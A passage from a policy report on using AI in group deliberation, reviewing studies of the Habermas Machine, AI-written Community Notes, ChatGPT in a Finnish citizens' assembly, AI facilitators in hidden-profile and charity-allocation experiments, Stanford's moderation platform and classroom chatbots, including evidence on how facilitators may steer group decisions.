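Criticism improved the statements. About two-thirds of participants preferred the revised version to the original. To test whether people simply liked the text they had worked on last, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked revisions that used the criticisms higher than those that ignored them.

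The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 and an evenly split group scores 0. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise was equivalent to this happening in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

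Groups that only read and rated one another's written opinions did not become less divided. This suggests that mediation reduced division in a way that exposure to other views did not. The mediator need not have been a machine, since an exploratory analysis found that opinions also converged when the human mediator's statement won.

To see whether the statements treated minorities fairly, the researchers used software to place each text on a line from disagreement to agreement, then estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced the statement. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism gave them somewhat more influence than their share of the group. Despite this added influence on the statements, opinion moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority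 grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%.

The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. It met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert evidence that an assembly normally hears. Agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

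Separate groups moving in the same direction might mean that some arguments persuade most people who hear them. It might also be steering, where the tool rather than the members' own reasons causes the change. The researchers checked whether opinions moved further towards agreement in groups whose statements leaned that way, and found no statistically significant link. This is mildly reassuring, but the estimated link was positive, and the test covered only which side a statement leaned towards, not which arguments it left out. The researchers also had no similar assembly without the tool to compare with.

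### Agreement as a target

Several critics object to the machine's purpose, however well it works. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises three of their arguments. Volpe points out that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to be organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a particular idea of what deliberation should achieve. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

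A machine designed to draft statements that win agreement may also favour platitudes, as the cross-group score in Polis does. A statement that students should use technology responsibly would probably win more agreement than any draft that mentioned a ban, but it would leave the school with no rule about homework.

The 2026 review concedes that aiming for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. It replies to the critics that common ground can include a clear account of a disagreement. A statement might say that the group agrees on disclosure but disagrees about younger pupils, and the school could then put the disputed point to a vote. People may endorse such a statement because it describes the dispute fairly, even if it does not match their own view.

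This is a good answer, but the researchers tested a different use. They trained the models on drafts that people liked, which doesn't guarantee that the drafts will acknowledge disagreement. Zaghouani would require every draft to list the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Software would also link each clause to the contributions behind it, and check the link by generating the draft again without them. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and no draft would pass until people had ratified it. The proposal has not been tested, and the links might be wrong. Even so, listing the unresolved conflicts would take little effort, and a group could start requiring it now.

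### What participants lose by not meeting

Another objection is that the participants never meet. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the study, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democracy. People who have eaten lunch together may keep to a compromise that strangers would abandon. The 2026 review agrees that private mediation provides little of the trust, empathy and reciprocity that can develop when people meet in person, and says it is unknown whether a proposal needs these to last.

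Privacy also has advantages. Nobody can dominate the discussion or sneer at an unpopular opinion, and the AI takes in a shy person's paragraph on the same terms as a confident person's. But the 2024 study didn't test whether this is better than meeting. Its comparison groups stayed divided, but they rated one another's paragraphs without talking, so we don't know whether an evening of discussion would have brought them closer together.

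### Time, fairness and scale

Tessler and colleagues base their case for the machine more on speed, fairness and scale than on its skill. It writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. It gives every participant's predicted ranking equal weight. The study's groups had at most five people, but a model could in theory take in the opinions of hundreds, which no human mediator could manage.

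Most of the time saved is the mediator's. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back, and proposes AI representatives as a remedy. Fairness depends on how accurate the predictions are and also on the drafts, because the designers included no special mechanism to make the candidate statements represent the group's range of opinion.

Scale is the most attractive part of the case for machine-drafted statements and the hardest to check. A member of a group of five can tell whether a statement reflects the five opinions, but nobody can do that for 1,000 opinions, some of which the model might have invented. The 2026 review therefore suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements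 at every level.

That would make checking much easier, but a rare objection would have to be kept through three rounds of drafting. If three wheelchair users sat at three different tables, their point about the steps might appear in three of the 100 table statements, and the machine might then drop it when merging them. The review presents the scheme as an idea for testing.

### Whether choosing among drafts puts a group in charge

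The members of a Habermas Machine group write the opinions, rank the statements and criticise the winning statement. They do far more than a head teacher who corrects a date in a policy written by a model and then approves it. Like the assembly members in Esch, they can also tell when a text misrepresents them.

Still, the participants control less than the voting suggests. The researchers chose the questions from a list that a language model had generated, and the model wrote every statement. For each statement that reached the participants, 15 others had already lost a simulated election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them. The participants could not propose a draft of their own, nor could they reject the whole set, since a ranking always produces a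 winner.

By this report's definitions, the drafting is therefore human-in-the-loop, because the group reviews what the model drafts. Natarajan and colleagues count a physician who picks a treatment from an AI's list and then tailors it as AI-in-the-loop. That physician has more freedom than the participants, who can't change a statement directly and can only criticise it and hope that the model responds.

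The same software could serve an AI-in-the-loop process if members could edit the text, enter their own drafts and reject every draft. Similarly, the 2026 review describes the machine's statements as proposals for people to approve or reject, and suggests that a human facilitator could edit them before the group sees them. These changes don't require better AI, but they would take up some of the time the machine saves.

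### Community Notes and its rating model

Community Notes, on the social media platform X, gives people more of these powers. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note to everyone only if the ratings meet its standard. The program began in 2021 with only human writers. In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed letting language models write notes too, while humans alone would still rate them. X admitted the first AI writer that September.

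Like the cross-group score in Polis, X's system does not go by a simple majority. It rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, using a model that treats each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates all of these numbers together from past ratings. It has no data on who is on the left or right, but Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the viewpoint number closely follows political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right.

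Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the baseline and generosity add up to 0.5 for every rater, and each rater's viewpoint is either −1 or +1.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Slant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bridging note | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Slant fully explains the partisan note's ratings, so its helpfulness score is zero. The score would still be zero if nine in ten raters leaned left and 90% of all raters called the note helpful. The bridging note scores high because only helpfulness can explain why both sides liked it. X shows notes whose helpfulness score passes a threshold.

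This model gives each rater a position on a scale, so its result, unlike the Polis score, does not depend on where the software draws the line between groups. The full calculation also pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome this. The example leaves out that pull, but it matters when comparing AI writers with people.

### How AI-written notes fare

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. 13.07% of the AI notes reached helpful status, versus 18.02% of the human ones.

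Timing probably explains much of that gap. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, so the AI notes had less evidence to overcome the pull towards zero. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 compared with 0.18).

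Individual ratings also favoured the AI notes. In one version of the analysis, neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 10 points higher out of 100, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. This weakens the claim that the notes appeal to people across the political spectrum. Raters also praised the AI notes' sources more often and found the notes less argumentative.

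Raters also marked AI notes as "not needed" in 37% of critical ratings, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI writer could find the facts but was worse at judging whether anyone needed them, and it often corrected jokes, satire or plain opinions.

By mid-2026 AI writers had become much more important. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. One AI writer, which the team built, wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that X showed as helpful. It was also no longer late, and on posts where it and another writer both proposed notes, its note came first 60% of the time.

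The platform limits how many notes an AI can publish each day, based on its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, as a share of its total. A writer that scores 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may publish 500. The limit protects raters' time, which becomes the scarce resource once drafts take almost no effort to produce.

Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI note and saw no need for another. Some people may also have stopped looking for posts to correct because an AI writer usually posts a note first. The figures can't separate these explanations, and the difference affects whether volunteers could take over again if the AI writers were removed.

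Community Notes is still an AI-in-the-loop design. It ran for more than four years without AI writers, and people decide which notes appear. Anyone who dislikes the AI's note can rate it unhelpful or write a better one, and if no note wins enough support, X shows none. A Habermas Machine group could not write its own statement or reject all of the AI's.

But models now make many choices before the raters do. The team's writer uses one model to pick promising posts and others to discard drafts that seem likely to fail. On the largest feed, it drafted notes for about 77,000 posts in four weeks and submitted notes for about 9,000. Another model can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail. As in the Habermas Machine, predicted votes determine much of what real voters see. The writer's code is public and outsiders can run competing writers, which is a safeguard.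 Still, it would be healthier if one writer did not produce half of what readers see.

Miller and colleagues counted a note as successful if it was rated helpful, and did not check whether it was true. They cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but it came out before AI writers joined. A model trained on past ratings could learn to write notes that raters find helpful even when they are wrong. Notes at least concern factual claims that a sceptical rater can look up, unlike a dispute over a school's homework policy.

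### Writing a citizens' statement in Finland

A Finnish citizens' assembly tried using AI to draft text that members could meet to debate and rewrite. In January and February 2025, about 50 people chosen by lottery met for six days, two of them online, to advise ministries on household energy use in a statement of key facts and recommendations. Jäske, Leino and colleagues (2025), in *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* ("AI in support of deliberative citizen discussion"), describe how the organisers used ChatGPT at several stages and gave members different rights at each.

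One use of ChatGPT was to condense the members' questions for experts. At the first meeting, it merged the questions from all the small groups into nine. At the second, the groups wrote and chose their own questions. At the third, ChatGPT condensed the questions again, and for one topic it reduced each group's questions to two. The members could decide which of these to ask first but could not edit them. After each meeting, they rated the questions from 0 to 10.

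| Average rating | First meeting (ChatGPT) | Second meeting (members) | Third meeting (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Useful | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Understandable | 8.2 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

ChatGPT's first set of questions scored highest, so the ratings do not show that people write better questions than it does. The topics also became narrower from one meeting to the next, and Jäske and colleagues suggest that the novelty may have worn off. But members complained that the third set was vague and too "nice". Moderators noticed that nearly every group got the same questions, so the experts' answers covered a narrow range of topics.

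The organisers were more concerned that ChatGPT had dropped critical questions even from the popular first set, including one about whether Finland has to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. The experts said afterwards that the questions members wrote themselves had put them in a difficult position. Members could easily rate a smooth question as clear and useful, but they could not judge how the experts would have answered a harder one. Satisfaction surveys may therefore not show whether an assembly is getting the answers it most needs from its experts, including those the experts would rather not give.

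Drafting the statement went better because the members could change the text. ChatGPT condensed 27 draft facts into at most ten, which the small groups checked and reworded before voting for eight. It only sorted the 120 or so draft recommendations under headings. The members then merged and edited them, voted 22 into the statement and approved the whole text unanimously. A fact-check of the final facts found one thing to correct.

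This took longer than the organisers had planned. Editing the facts online was especially awkward because each moderator had to take notes, share a screen and run the discussion at the same time. At the end of that day, the moderators rated how finished the facts were, giving an average of 3.6 out of 10. Jäske and colleagues conclude that organisers should set aside enough time for editing and always return the AI's output to the people whose words went into it, so that they can restore lost ideas and criticisms. They also want the members to keep the final say over the text.

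One moderator worried that members may take less care over their sentences if they know the sentences are input for ChatGPT. Editing rights would not solve this problem. No member said this, and the pilot had no parallel assembly without AI for comparison. An organiser could reduce the risk by having each group finish its own wording before it goes into any software, as the Finnish groups did when they wrote the questions that the experts found hardest.

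## AI facilitators in live group discussion

An AI facilitator is a language model that joins a group's live discussion to summarise, prompt or question, but has no vote. The Finnish assembly, by contrast, used ChatGPT between discussions to condense what members had already written. With an AI facilitator, the members still do the talking and make the decision, and they could carry on without it, so this is an AI-in-the-loop design. But the facilitator often acts without human approval during the conversation, because nobody has time to check each message before the group sees it.

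AI facilitators are attractive mainly because human ones are expensive. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) looked up 316 professional facilitators in the United States and found that they typically charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day, which few committees would pay for a half-hour meeting.

### How a facilitator decides when to speak

A chatbot in a group discussion must first decide whether to speak, whereas a chatbot with one user replies whenever the user writes. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built a facilitator that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to make this decision and, in a separate step, to write the message.

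1. The software checks the group's chat for new messages every ten seconds.
2. When it finds one, it asks the model to score three possible responses from 0 to 100 by how helpful each would be at that moment. They are a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's-advocate message, which argues against the option the group is settling on.
3. If the highest score is above 70, the software asks the model to write that message in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise the facilitator stays silent.
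4. Before posting, the software checks the chat again. If anyone has written in the meantime, it discards the message and starts over.

Under the scoring instructions, a summary scores higher when members repeat points, a nudge when a member has been silent for a long time, and a devil's-advocate message when the group agrees quickly without any objections. Each response scores lower if the facilitator has used it recently.

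Suppose three people on a hiring panel have all spoken and agree on a candidate within two minutes. The model might score a summary at 40, a nudge at 20 and a devil's-advocate message at 85, so the facilitator would argue for another candidate. If the top score were 65, below the threshold of 70, the facilitator would say nothing. Córdova and colleagues chose this threshold with the help of pilot conversations. A lower one would make the facilitator interrupt more often, but they did not test whether another threshold would lead to better decisions.

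### A group in which nobody has all the facts

Córdova and colleagues tested whether this facilitator helped groups in a hidden-profile task, where each member knows some facts that the others lack. The group can identify the best option only by combining these facts. Groups often fail because they mostly discuss what everybody already knows.

Here, three people had to choose among three candidates for a university post. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, which were divided up like this:

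| Exceptional ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Known only to the first member | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Known only to the second member | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to the third member | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Before the discussion, the first member sees three exceptional ratings for A, one for B and two for C, so prefers A. Counting the same way, the second member prefers B and the third prefers C. They can tell that A is the best only by pooling what they know.

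The experiment involved 414 people in 138 groups of three, who talked by text chat. A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one that wrote to each member privately, and a third had one that wrote to the whole group. Members earned a bonus if all three voted for the best candidate. This happened in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%) and in 26 of the 46 groups with each kind of facilitator (56.5%).

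The facilitator could not supply the answer, because it received the candidates' ratings only if members mentioned them. But the instructions for the shared facilitator listed which topics each member had private information about, such as teaching or funding. A facilitator at a town meeting would rarely have this information.

Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unassisted groups. Groups with the private facilitator revealed 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. But they repeated common knowledge about half as often as unassisted groups, after adjusting for how much each group discussed. Participants preferred the shared facilitator, and some complained that the private one told each member something different.

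Sharing facts explains only part of the improvement. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and facilitated groups were much more likely to agree. The paper gives this result as odds ratios, from which one can work out the number of groups:

| Groups out of 46 | No facilitator | Private facilitator | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
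| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Among the groups that agreed, 65% chose the right candidate without a facilitator, 70% with a private one and 68% with a shared one. So the facilitators mostly helped by getting more groups to agree, and hardly changed how often an agreed choice was correct. The extra agreement was still useful, since most of it was on the right candidate. Its benefit would be less clear for a question with no right answer.

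### More facts without better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues had already tested an AI facilitator on a hidden-profile task and found no improvement in decisions. They asked 281 groups of five to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message asking everyone to share what they knew, some had a sixth participant as a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which wrote to the group every 90 seconds.

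The AI facilitator got group members to contribute more. Its groups mentioned about 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than unassisted groups, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of unassisted groups. One likely reason is that it addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages ("Red, we haven't heard from you"), while human facilitators did so in only 25% of theirs.

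Yet only 23% of groups with an AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% of unassisted groups, 30% of groups with a human facilitator and 21% of groups that saw the message. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The groups seem to have had trouble using the facts they shared. If each group had counted the good and bad points its members mentioned, 63% of the groups with an AI facilitator would have picked the best city. But the groups' choices depended much more on what members said about the city that had looked best at the start.

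Several differences might explain why Córdova and colleagues found an improvement and Alsobay and colleagues did not. In the city task, every member began with facts that favoured the same wrong city, whereas the hiring groups began divided. GPT-4o spoke on a timer and was not told to challenge an early favourite. Alsobay and colleagues also counted the majority's choice, and 254 of their 281 groups were unanimous anyway, so helping people agree could not improve the result. Groups should probably look for a facilitator that questions their first choice, because sharing more information may not be enough.

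### Dividing money among charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 879 people helped decide how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities, a question with no right answer. The charities' causes ranged from wildlife to humanitarian aid in Sudan. Participants worked in groups of three over three rounds. In each round, members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the choice by text for five minutes, and then divided the budget again. The more a group agreed, the more its choices counted in the final payout.

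The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on three models. The second, with 675 people, compared two kinds of facilitator with no facilitator. One kind mainly summarised the discussion, and the other used a list of common discussion problems, such as agreeing too early without giving reasons.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. The groups had little room to improve, since the median agreement score after the first discussion was already 91 out of 100. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and those who cared most about the result were the least likely to want no facilitator. However, all the participants had volunteered for an online study, and the wider public may be less willing to join an AI-run discussion.

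The level of agreement hardly changed, but some allocations did. Groups with the problem-spotting facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget than groups with no facilitator, and groups with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less.

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators gave extra weight to unusual proposals by repeating them. Suppose one member casually proposes a split of 60, 30 and 10, and the others have no figures in mind. If the facilitator writes "One proposal is 60, 30 and 10. What does everyone think?", the members may start from those numbers and adjust them slightly.

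The transcripts don't show that a facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, although many participants gave this as their reason for preferring one. Members' shares of the messages were about as unequal with a facilitator as without, and the three members together wrote 14 messages per round with one and 15 without. Participants' average rating of how heard they felt after each round was 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without.

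Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which may be slightly too strong. If a summary repeats a quiet member's point and the others take it up, that member has gained influence without sending another message. But nobody measured such influence here, so the participants' impression is unconfirmed.

Neither this experiment nor the hiring experiment included human facilitators, so they can't show whether an AI facilitates better or worse than a person. Parisi and colleagues reply that nobody hires a professional facilitator for a five-minute meeting. That is fair for a staff meeting, but citizens' assemblies do employ facilitators, and an organiser who wants to replace them with AI needs to know how the two compare. The city experiment did include human facilitators, but they were ordinary participants given brief instructions.

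### Why a right answer makes a difference

In the hiring task, each hidden fact has a definite value. A nudge that brings out another exceptional rating for candidate A moves the group closer to the right answer, and a summary that counts the ratings then does much of the comparison between candidates. Members of the charity groups all had the same information, so there were no hidden facts to bring out, and they could not settle by counting whether protecting wildlife matters more than free eye surgery.

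When a task has a right answer, researchers can also tell whether a facilitator improved the decision. If a summary leads a hiring panel to choose candidate A, the correct choice, they record an improvement in accuracy. If a similar summary leads a group to give less money to a women's charity, they can tell that the software changed the decision, but not whether the decision got better or worse. Measuring agreement doesn't resolve this, since a group of three can agree because two members gave up arguing.

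These experiments also used different models, instructions and measures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of discussing facts rather than values. A facilitator might help more in a dispute where people start far apart. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help when there is no correct answer.

Most real decisions involve both facts and values. In the school assembly that is writing an AI policy, one parent may know that some dyslexic students use a chatbot to read their worksheets aloud. This is like a hidden fact in the hiring task, and a well-timed nudge could prompt the parent to share it with all 24 members. Whether homework should mainly train memory or judgment is a question of values, closer to the charity task. The assembly could therefore let a facilitator ask quiet members what they know, but not let it propose compromises or repeat one member's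 figures to everyone. This division seems sensible, though these experiments did not test it.

### How much a facilitator can steer a group

The shift away from the Global Fund for Women is evidence of steering. Parisi and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory because they had designed the study to measure agreement, but the result is unlikely to have appeared just because they checked many charities. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

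For comparison, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which a model tried to change people's views on British political issues. On a 100-point scale, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) further than reading a message it had written, which implies that the conversation moved people by about 10 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

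The largest reported shift from a facilitator that wasn't told to favour any charity was roughly half the immediate effect of a model that was trying to persuade. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a share of a budget and the other is a level of agreement. But it suggests that ordinary facilitation influences people less than open persuasion does, and that someone who secretly told a facilitator to favour one side might influence them much more.

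Small shifts can still matter when one model facilitates many groups. The slight biases of 100 human facilitators will partly cancel out if they differ, but one model facilitating all 100 groups may shift every group the same way, and the combined result will look like public opinion.

An organiser could check for this by leaving some tables without a facilitator and comparing their decisions. However, Parisi and colleagues needed 225 groups to measure these shifts, so a town with ten tables would almost certainly miss a shift of five points. The software's makers are much better placed to run this test, and a town could ask them for the results before using the software.

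### A facilitator that learned to speak less

AI facilitators also tend to write a lot. In the first charity study, the Gemini and GPT facilitators each wrote more than 500 words in a five-minute discussion, while the three human participants combined wrote about 100 to 120.

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this by having a model learn from real discussions. They collected 432 conversations in which groups of three debated a policy, negotiated over money or chose a charity. An AI facilitator ran these discussions using instructions the researchers had written for each task. A model then read the transcripts and the participants' feedback, and wrote its own rules for facilitating. It revised these rules repeatedly, while another model judged whether each new version led to better messages than the last.

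The result was a single set of 53 rules that anyone can read, used for all three tasks. Many concern when to stay silent, for example while people are exchanging messages quickly or after one member has asked another a question. Others require the facilitator to ask one person one question, and to avoid suggesting numbers that might become the group's starting point. That last rule addresses the steering that Parisi and colleagues suspected in the charity discussions, although Liu and colleagues did not test whether the rule reduced it.

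The new facilitator then led 462 conversations with new participants. It spoke 24.7% less often than the original facilitators and used 29.0% fewer words. Participants reported less friction and anger (1.42 out of 5, compared with 1.60) and felt very slightly more comfortable speaking.

AI facilitation did not produce better decisions. The share of groups that agreed on a charity fell from 88.2% to 83.8%, and the share that reached a valid deal in the negotiation fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. Both declines could be due to chance, but facilitation may also have made outcomes slightly worse.

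Liu and colleagues ran the two sets of conversations at different times instead of assigning groups at random, and the later participants started with lower expectations of an AI facilitator. Every group also had some kind of facilitator. If discussions became friendlier because the facilitator spoke 25% less, it would be worth testing whether they would be friendlier still if the facilitator said nothing.

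### Stanford's automated moderator

A facilitator can also bring up arguments the group hasn't mentioned. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested this in ten-minute discussions about whether to use AI in healthcare. The bot widened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI. This could help a group whose members all think alike, but it means the model determines which arguments are missing.

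*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which runs video discussions, usually among 8 to 15 people. Members join a queue to speak, and the software limits the length of each turn. It can privately encourage a quiet member to speak. It may also suggest an argument that the group has barely discussed, but only one that the organisers have checked in advance.

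The platform otherwise does less than the facilitators in the chat experiments. It has no name or personality, gives no summaries of people's views and does not correct false statements. The group votes on procedural matters, such as whether to move to the next topic, and a human supervisor handles reports of abuse. This arrangement is AI-in-the-loop by the definitions used here, although Gelauff and colleagues describe it as keeping "a human in the loop".

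More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025, including those in the Taiwanese digital ministry's online assembly of March 2024. Its developers designed it for Deliberative Polling, a method created by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, let them discuss the subject and put questions to experts, and then survey them again. Participants don't have to agree on anything, so there is no need for the software to push them towards a consensus. A town that needs an agreed text would have to write it another way.

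*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports on one of the largest of these polls, in which 962 Americans discussed climate and energy in 2021. A separate sample of 661 answered the same surveys without taking part. The participants' views on 22 of the 27 most divisive questions changed significantly compared with the other sample's. The gap between the parties narrowed, mainly because Republicans became more supportive of climate action, though Democrats also became more favourable to nuclear power.

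Some effects seem to have lasted. Before the congressional elections a year later, participants who considered climate the most important issue were more likely than non-participants with the same priority to want Democrats to control Congress. Participants who considered climate unimportant were less likely to want this than non-participants who shared that view. The discussion may therefore have helped people connect their votes with their own priorities.

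This study compares people who deliberated with people who did not, so it can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of the briefing materials, the experts or the other participants. Nearly all the changes favoured more action on climate, which might reflect good arguments or a slant in the materials. Human organisers can steer a group too, but any steering by them would have happened before the software opened the first discussion.

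*Good deliberation regardless of mode*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a trial in Finland that came closer to isolating the moderator's effect. The trial randomly assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel taxes in person with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on Stanford's platform without a human moderator. According to Gelauff and colleagues, opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings, and a later trial in Nepal had mostly similar results.

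This is some of the most reassuring evidence about steering. If the automated moderator strongly influenced opinions, they should have moved differently on the platform than in the rooms with human moderators. But with a little over 200 people in each setting, a shift as small as the one in the charity experiment could easily have gone unnoticed. The software also mostly keeps time and manages a queue, so the result gives little reassurance about a language model that summarises and argues.

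### A chatbot that waits for questions

An AI that speaks only when someone asks it something won't interrupt an assembly's discussion. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a trial in a medium-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, where an assembly discussed how to encourage democratic participation. Researchers at the University of Wuppertal built a chatbot for the assembly and filled its database with the information experts had given the members. Members could ask it questions whenever they liked.

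This gives members more control than a facilitator does, since they choose when to use it and can ignore it. It might particularly help someone who missed a point in a presentation and doesn't want to ask in front of everyone. Blank observed the assembly, surveyed members before, during and after it, and interviewed some of them, but the published abstract includes no results.

If a member asks a question-and-answer chatbot something alone and gets a wrong answer, the others may never find out why that member changed their mind, whereas the whole room hears an expert's answer to a question asked aloud and somebody may challenge it. The assembly could reduce this risk by displaying all the chatbot's questions and answers, without names, where everyone can read them.

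### Comparing the two designs directly

Most of these experiments compare groups that have an AI facilitator with groups that don't, or one facilitator with another. None randomly assigned groups to a human-in-the-loop or an AI-in-the-loop process, which would be the most direct way to compare the two.

In the closest experiment, *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, Italian master's students worked in teams of four on 19 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 13 of them. After answering alone, members of some teams saw the AI's answer and then discussed the puzzle for two minutes. Other teams discussed it for a minute and chose an answer before seeing the AI's, then had another minute to reconsider.

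Teams that saw the AI's answer first got 79% of the puzzles right, and teams that talked first got 75%. Both did better than the AI alone, at 68%. The teams that talked first were less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice but more likely to reject its correct advice. The four-point gap means very little because there were only six or seven teams in total (the paper is inconsistent about the number).

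Natali and colleagues also tested only the timing of the advice. Every team could reject the AI's answer and choose another, so no team was limited to approving the machine's answer. Logic puzzles have right answers, so they resemble the hiring task more than a dispute over homework.

A better test would have several dozen groups write a policy on the same subject, such as the use of AI in schools. Half would receive a model's draft, which they could correct, approve or reject. The other half would write their own and could use a model to find information, prompt quiet members and tidy the wording. Researchers could give one member of each group an important but unusual fact, such as the one about dyslexic students, and see how often it reached the final text. They could also ask people outside the groups to judge the policies without knowing how each was written. This trial would cost more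 than a study of ten-minute chats between strangers, but much less than a government might spend on adopting the wrong design.

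## Student discussions and school decisions about AI

Finnish researchers have since run a similar trial. In April 2026, 86 small groups of students at the University of Turku wrote recommendations on the use of AI in their studies, some with help from AI and some without. The resulting rules would apply to the students themselves, so they had more at stake than strangers choosing a host city for an imaginary sporting event.

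Other uses of AI in student discussions aim only to get students talking to one another, without having to make a decision. Two examples, a trial with Afghan students and a chat platform called Sway, show what such tools might do and how easily their results can mislead.

### A chatbot after an online lecture

The Taliban bar women and girls in Afghanistan from secondary and higher education, and many women study instead through nonprofits' online courses. Online classes can have hundreds of students, and one instructor can't keep many discussions going at once. Haqbeen, Sahab and Ito (2025), in *Assessment of the LLM-based Chatbots on Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, tested whether a chatbot could help.

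The three Kyoto University researchers recruited 80 computer science students in Afghanistan. They randomly assigned 40 to discussions with an instructor and a chatbot, and the other 40 to discussions with only an instructor. Everyone attended the same 50-minute lecture on the role of information in society. The students then split into eight groups of five women and five men and spent 40 minutes on an online forum discussing what they had learned. The instructor moved between the groups at random.

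The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and appeared in four of the groups under the name "Facilitator". The researchers had written 17 messages for it in advance, which asked students to name the main points, then connect them with real life, and finally sum up. GPT-4 could post a message as written or adapt it to the conversation, and it sometimes wrote a new one modelled on the 17. In the LearnLM tutoring trial, teachers checked every message before a student saw it. With Facilitator, people did most of their work before the discussion began, which takes much less of their time, but nobody could stop a bad adaptation from reaching students.

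| Average per student | Instructor only | Instructor and chatbot | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 5.11 | 8.73 | Unlikely |
| Replies | 6.72 | 8.78 | Yes |
| Words | 67.92 | 224.65 | Yes |
| Likes received | 2.88 | 0.78 | Very unlikely |

Students with the chatbot posted about 70% more. The abstract also lists replies among the significant gains, but the results section does not support this. The threefold difference in words written could still be due to chance, which probably means that a few students wrote a great deal and most did not.

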